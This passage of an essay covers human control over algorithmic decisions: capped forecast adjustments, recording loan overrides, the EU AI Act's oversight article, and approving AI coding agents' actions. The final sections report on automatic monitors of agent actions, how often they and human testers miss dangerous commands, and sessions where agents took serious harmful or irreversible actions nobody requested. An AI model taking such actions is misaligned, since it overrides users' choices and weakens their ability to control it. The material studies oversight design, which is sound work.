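In their first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 students on a maths test, much the same task as in Sele and Chugunova's later experiment. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most of them then chose between its forecasts and their own. Only 32% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace any 10 of the 20.

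A second study, with 816 people online, varied the cap on adjustments. About 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when the cap was 2. Even people with the 2-percentile cap moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People apparently wanted some control over the result, but didn't much mind if it was small.

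People also prefer to be able to adjust forecasts made by another person. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. When participants could make slight changes to these forecasts, the share who accepted them rose from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the model's forecasts (46% to 69%).

The third study, with 818 people, examined what happens after people have seen the model make mistakes. Participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they were, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely, and 24.5 for those who used only their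 own forecasts. These differences may partly reflect who chose each method, but participants whom the researchers randomly offered the capped method also did better than those offered free adjustment. Participants with the cap were about as satisfied with their method as those without it.

The cap helped mainly by making people more willing to use the model. In the first round of the third study, everyone had to use the model. Participants who had to accept its forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could adjust them freely, and slightly but not significantly better than those with a cap. A lender that already requires its officers to start from the AI's figure should therefore expect less from a cap than these studies suggest, although a cap may make the officers resent the AI less.

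More importantly, participants saw only the nine facts the model used, so none could know, for example, that a student had been ill on the day of the test. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may sometimes increase accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, and that a tight cap may not help in those cases.

### What a cap costs when the AI lacks a fact

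Suppose the AI forecasts sales of 100 loaves, but the bakery owner knows of an order that brings the true figure to 160. If overrides can change the forecast by at most 10%, she can enter no more than 110. The final forecast is then 50 loaves too low, even though she knew the right number.

Suppose the AI's forecast of 100 loaves is the best one on ordinary days, but the owner raises or lowers it by 20 loaves if nothing stops her. The next table assumes that a large order arrives on 5% of days.

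| Rule | Average miss, ordinary day | Miss, day with an order | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment | 20 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Cap of 10% | 10 | 50 | 12.0 |
| Cap of 2% | 2 | 58 | 4.8 |
| No adjustment | 0 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Cap of 2%, lifted when she reports an order | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |

A fixed cap allows small changes, which are mostly noise on ordinary days, and blocks large ones, which only an unusual fact could justify. In this example, tightening the cap improves the average result but makes the worst days worse. A manager who looked only at the average would ban adjustments, and the bakery would run out of bread whenever a school placed an order.

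The last row of the table is a design inference, because Dietvorst and colleagues tested only fixed limits. It combines their finding that people accept even a very tight cap with the fact that large corrections are right mainly in unusual cases. The cap could loosen automatically when a detector flags a case, as it would flag the 22-year-old founder's. It could also loosen when the officer names a relevant fact that the AI lacks, even if the file looks ordinary. She needs this second route for the builder, because no detector would flag his case for the settled debt.

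People could invoke the exception too often. If the bakery owner wrongly reports an order on an ordinary day and moves the forecast by 20 loaves, she loses the protection of the cap. If she does this on more than about 6% of ordinary days, banning adjustments would produce better forecasts. Asking for something checkable, such as the name of the school or a bank statement, should make mistaken exceptions rarer.

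The control could limit the number of changes instead of their size. Participants who could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts were about as willing to use it as those with a cap on each change, and in a supplementary study, willingness again depended little on how many forecasts participants could replace. An owner allowed three changes of any size a month could enter 160 on the day of the order. This resembles the limited number of overrides that Pokharel and colleagues analysed, and it gives her a reason not to waste one on a vague feeling. But the limit works badly when exceptions arrive together. After the factory closes, for example, an officer could use up a month's overrides on one street.

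### Asking only for what the AI lacks

A designer can also ask people for an adjustment instead of a forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, proposes the *private information adjustment*, in which a person says how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. The algorithm takes the answer as an input, so it can learn how much weight this person's adjustments deserve. People can improve the result this way even if their own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's.

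A simple model shows why the question matters. Let u be the true effect of what only the bakery owner knows, e her random error in reading the shared sales data, and v her random error in judging u. If she gives a complete forecast, the algorithm can subtract its own forecast from hers, which leaves u + e + v. If she gives only the adjustment, the algorithm receives u + v. Write S, A and B for the average squares of u, e and v, and suppose the three are unrelated and average zero. When the algorithm gives her input the best constant weight, the average squared error that remains is

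S(A + B)/(S + A + B) for the complete forecast, and

SB/(S + B) for the adjustment.

The adjustment is better by

S²A / [(S + B)(S + A + B)].

This advantage grows with A and shrinks with B. It disappears when A is zero, because someone who reads the shared data with perfect consistency adds no noise by repeating it. Ibrahim and colleagues proved the same pattern in their own models, and their experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supported it.

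With the figures from the earlier bakery example, S is 160 and A is 100. If the owner judges the size of an order perfectly, a complete forecast leaves a typical error of 7.8 loaves and the adjustment leaves none. If B is 40, the errors are 8.6 and 5.7 loaves. If B is 400, because she often hears vague rumours of orders and guesses at their size, the errors are 11.0 and 10.7 loaves. The new question therefore helps most when people have clear private facts but read the shared data unreliably, and it helps little when they have only rumours.

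To answer the question, she also needs to know what the algorithm already uses. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that adjustments are likely to do harm when they repeat information already in the computer's forecast or result from optimism or office politics. An officer might lower the AI's estimate for a seasonal business because "winter is coming", when the model already uses the month as an input. Listing the model's inputs beside the question would help, as feature transparency did in the experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A line of advice above the box may not be enough, since the review also describes an experiment in which guidance on when to adjust had no effect.

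For a yes-or-no decision, the lender could ask the officer to adjust the estimated risk, so that she doesn't have to decide whether to "trust" the AI. If the AI estimates the builder's risk of default at 50%, she might report that the settled debt should lower it to 20%, and the system would then compare the new figure with the lender's cutoff.

### What to record about an override

An entry such as "officer approved, AI recommended rejection" is enough to count overrides but not to learn from them. The next table shows a fuller record for the builder.

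| Field | Entry | What the lender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation and version | Reject, 50% risk | Whether an update has changed how often officers disagree |
| Officer's decision | Approve | How often she overrides |
| Reason, chosen from a short list | Late payment explained | Which kinds of override help |
| Missing fact | Customer has settled in full, seen on bank statement | What to add to the form |
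| Confidence | 80% sure he will repay | Whether her confident overrides do better than her doubtful ones |
| Outcome | Added when he repays or defaults | Whether the approval paid off |

When she decides, the officer should fill in everything in the record except the outcome, because people remember their reasons differently once they know how a loan turned out.

In the earlier example, an officer approved 120 applicants against the AI's advice. Thirty of them defaulted, and the lender lost $60,000. If she had recorded no reasons for her decisions, the obvious response would be to stop her from overriding the AI. But suppose she had recorded a reason for each loan.

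| Reason | Loans | Defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment explained and settled | 40 | 3 | +$22,000 |
| New contract promised | 30 | 7 | −$12,000 |
| Good impression of the owner | 50 | 20 | −$70,000 |

The lender would now want to keep the first kind of override and question the others, but it shouldn't be too sure. It earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, so it breaks even when one loan in six defaults. If loans with settled late payments truly defaulted at that rate, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing three or fewer defaults in 40 loans. With a dozen reasons on the list, at least one would probably look this good by chance.

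A lender can't see whether the loans it refused would have been repaid (the selective labels problem). To evaluate its refusals, it has to grant a random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse, much as the car-parts retailer randomly blocked its merchants' decisions. Override records also leave out the cases in which the officer agreed with the AI. Alur and colleagues' test for human expertise needs those cases too, which is another reason to hide the AI's recommendation at first on a random share of applications.

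The form can also change what people do. If overriding takes two minutes of typing and agreeing takes one click, a tired officer will agree. A lender could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of agreements. It should keep the form short, because in the fieldwork cited earlier, discretion moved to places that the records didn't cover.

Good records can help officers decide later cases. *Forecasting* describes a study in which people made better adjustments when they had a database of past outcomes from similar circumstances. An officer about to approve a builder's loan because his customer has paid could see that 37 of 40 borrowers approved for that reason repaid. If she were relying on a good impression instead, she could see that 20 of 50 defaulted.

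### Turning a recurring exception into an input

Forty overrides for the same reason in a year suggest that the AI's form lacks a question. The lender could add one that asks every applicant with a late payment whether the customer has since paid. The AI could then use the answer every time, whereas officers who have to telephone for it will call some builders and not others.

The lender can't set the new input's weight from the override records alone, because they cover only applicants whom an officer chose to approve. She may have picked applicants who had been paid and also sounded reliable. So the lender should collect the fact for all applicants for a while before retraining the model. It also needs a definition that officers will apply consistently, and proof from applicants, since they will soon learn which answer helps.

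The other limit is that some facts are too rare to estimate a default rate from. With 40 loans and three defaults, the estimated rate of 7.5% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is rough but usable. Officers should keep judging facts that turn up only twice a year, as well as those whose meaning depends on the details, such as a dispute between business partners.

When a fact becomes an input to the model, the lender has to tell the officers. Otherwise they will keep lowering the risk of every builder whose customer has paid, and the fact will count twice. The override records can also reveal this mistake, because overrides for that reason should become rare after the update. If they don't, either nobody has told the officers or the model gives the fact too little weight.

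### What the EU AI Act requires

The law will require some organisations to provide such controls. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers a person's ability to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. It also covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

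The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that a stop leave the system in a safe state. A system that only makes recommendations can stop at any moment, but stopping one halfway through a series of payments may leave some suppliers paid and others not, with no record of which. Its designers have to decide in advance whether a stop means finishing the current payment, cancelling it or undoing the whole series.

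The words "in any particular situation" matter to the loan officer because they concern the individual case. A policy that let staff switch the AI off for a day but not depart from its output for one builder would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Article 14 doesn't specify how large an adjustment staff must be able to make, but a lender that tightly capped changes would at least need to give the loan officer a way to set the output aside entirely.

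Critics object that the power to override doesn't make people able to use it well. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks over it. He thinks one difficulty is that people often can't see how a model reached its result. Article 14 partly addresses these concerns, since it also covers interpreting the output correctly and being aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But awareness may not help much. The physicians who heard an AI misclassify heart sounds were free to keep their own answers, and many gave up correct ones.

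The criticism is sound, but the legal power to override still matters because the officer who knows about the factory closure can act on it only if she has permission. The law can't guarantee that she also has time to read the file, some information beyond it, and a manager who won't penalise her for disagreeing. A lender could check its own oversight by measuring how often officers correct recommendations that are known to be wrong, since an override button that nobody uses correctly might pass an inspection without protecting anyone.

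### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI coding agent may read files, edit them, run commands and contact websites hundreds of times in a session. If it asks permission each time, nearly every request will be routine.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. The contrast with plans is more informative, though it has more than one explanation. A plan describes the intended result, which users can compare with what they wanted. Judging a single command takes technical knowledge, and the command may have no visible connection to the user's aims.

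In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much as research on alert fatigue would predict.

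The detailed counts also show that these testers would have added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the check blocked in the same test, and a check can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This result also favors the automatic check, but users chose their own mode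 and may have used each for different work.

Under the earlier formula, a prompt is worth less as the catch rate falls. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns an action that would cause $10,000 of damage. A user who catches 17% of such actions prevents an average of $1.70 of damage per prompt, and one who catches 5% prevents $0.50. If the second user earns $60 an hour and reads each prompt for 30 seconds, her time also costs $0.50 per prompt.

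Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

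The rates can't settle this, because they don't show whether users interrupted the turns that were going wrong. The reasons for interrupting give some support to Anthropic's reading. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, much like the telephone call about the builder. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An AI model sorted these reasons, so the shares are approximate.

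An interruption also has to come in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. Hardly anyone will watch an agent for that long, so a stop control is useful for such work only if something alerts the user or the agent pauses to ask. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

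### Asking only about unusual or irreversible actions

*Tiered approval* lets routine actions proceed without a check and checks only the others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can restore earlier versions through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to the automatic check. The second tier relies on reversal, and the third on approval by software.

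OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox. A second agent reviews the other 720, approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the first agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

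OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that the feature replaces the reviewer without giving the agent new permissions. The reviewing agent returns a rationale with each decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing agent correctly denied 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went further than it should, for example by deleting data irreversibly, but they warn against treating its review as a guarantee. Anthropic gives similar advice and still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

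Familiarity can also separate routine cases from unusual ones. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company lets its own agents reach expected internet destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a range check like one a lender might use for a founder's age. It has the same weakness, since a familiar website can still be the wrong place to send a particular file.

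Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and asks its user before each irreversible one would ask about eight times a day. However, a model made these classifications without the full context of each action. Most of the work was also low-risk, and an agent that handles payments would ask far more often.

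The example of the email also shows that irreversibility alone is a poor test. If the lender used an agent to prepare applications, it might send 200 emails a day asking for missing bank statements. None of them could be unsent, and almost none would matter. Paying out a loan is irreversible and expensive to get wrong. A sensible rule for the agent would weigh the likely damage as well:

| Action | Control |
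|---|---|
| Reading an applicant's file | None |
| Filling in a form that an officer will read | Reversal |
| Sending a standard request for a bank statement | Automatic check |
| Sending an email unlike any the lender has sent before | Approval |
| Paying out a loan | Approval |

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. An agent might correct an applicant's turnover, reclassify his trade and then recalculate his score, and each step could look routine. Approving the plan at the start would give the officer a chance to see where the steps lead, and users seem to read plans more critically than single requests. After that, the agent could ask her a question only if it departs from the plan or is about to do something final.

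The few questions that remain should be easy to answer well. "Allow this command?" gives a user little information for deciding. A better prompt would state what will change, whether she can undo it, and why this action needs her approval when the last hundred did not.

A lender should keep records of these approvals too, but interpret them more cautiously than loan overrides. The testers approved even most of the dangerous commands, so 200 approvals of the same kind of action show mainly that people click "yes", which is not a good reason to stop asking them. Better evidence is what happened after the action ran and whether anyone had to undo it.
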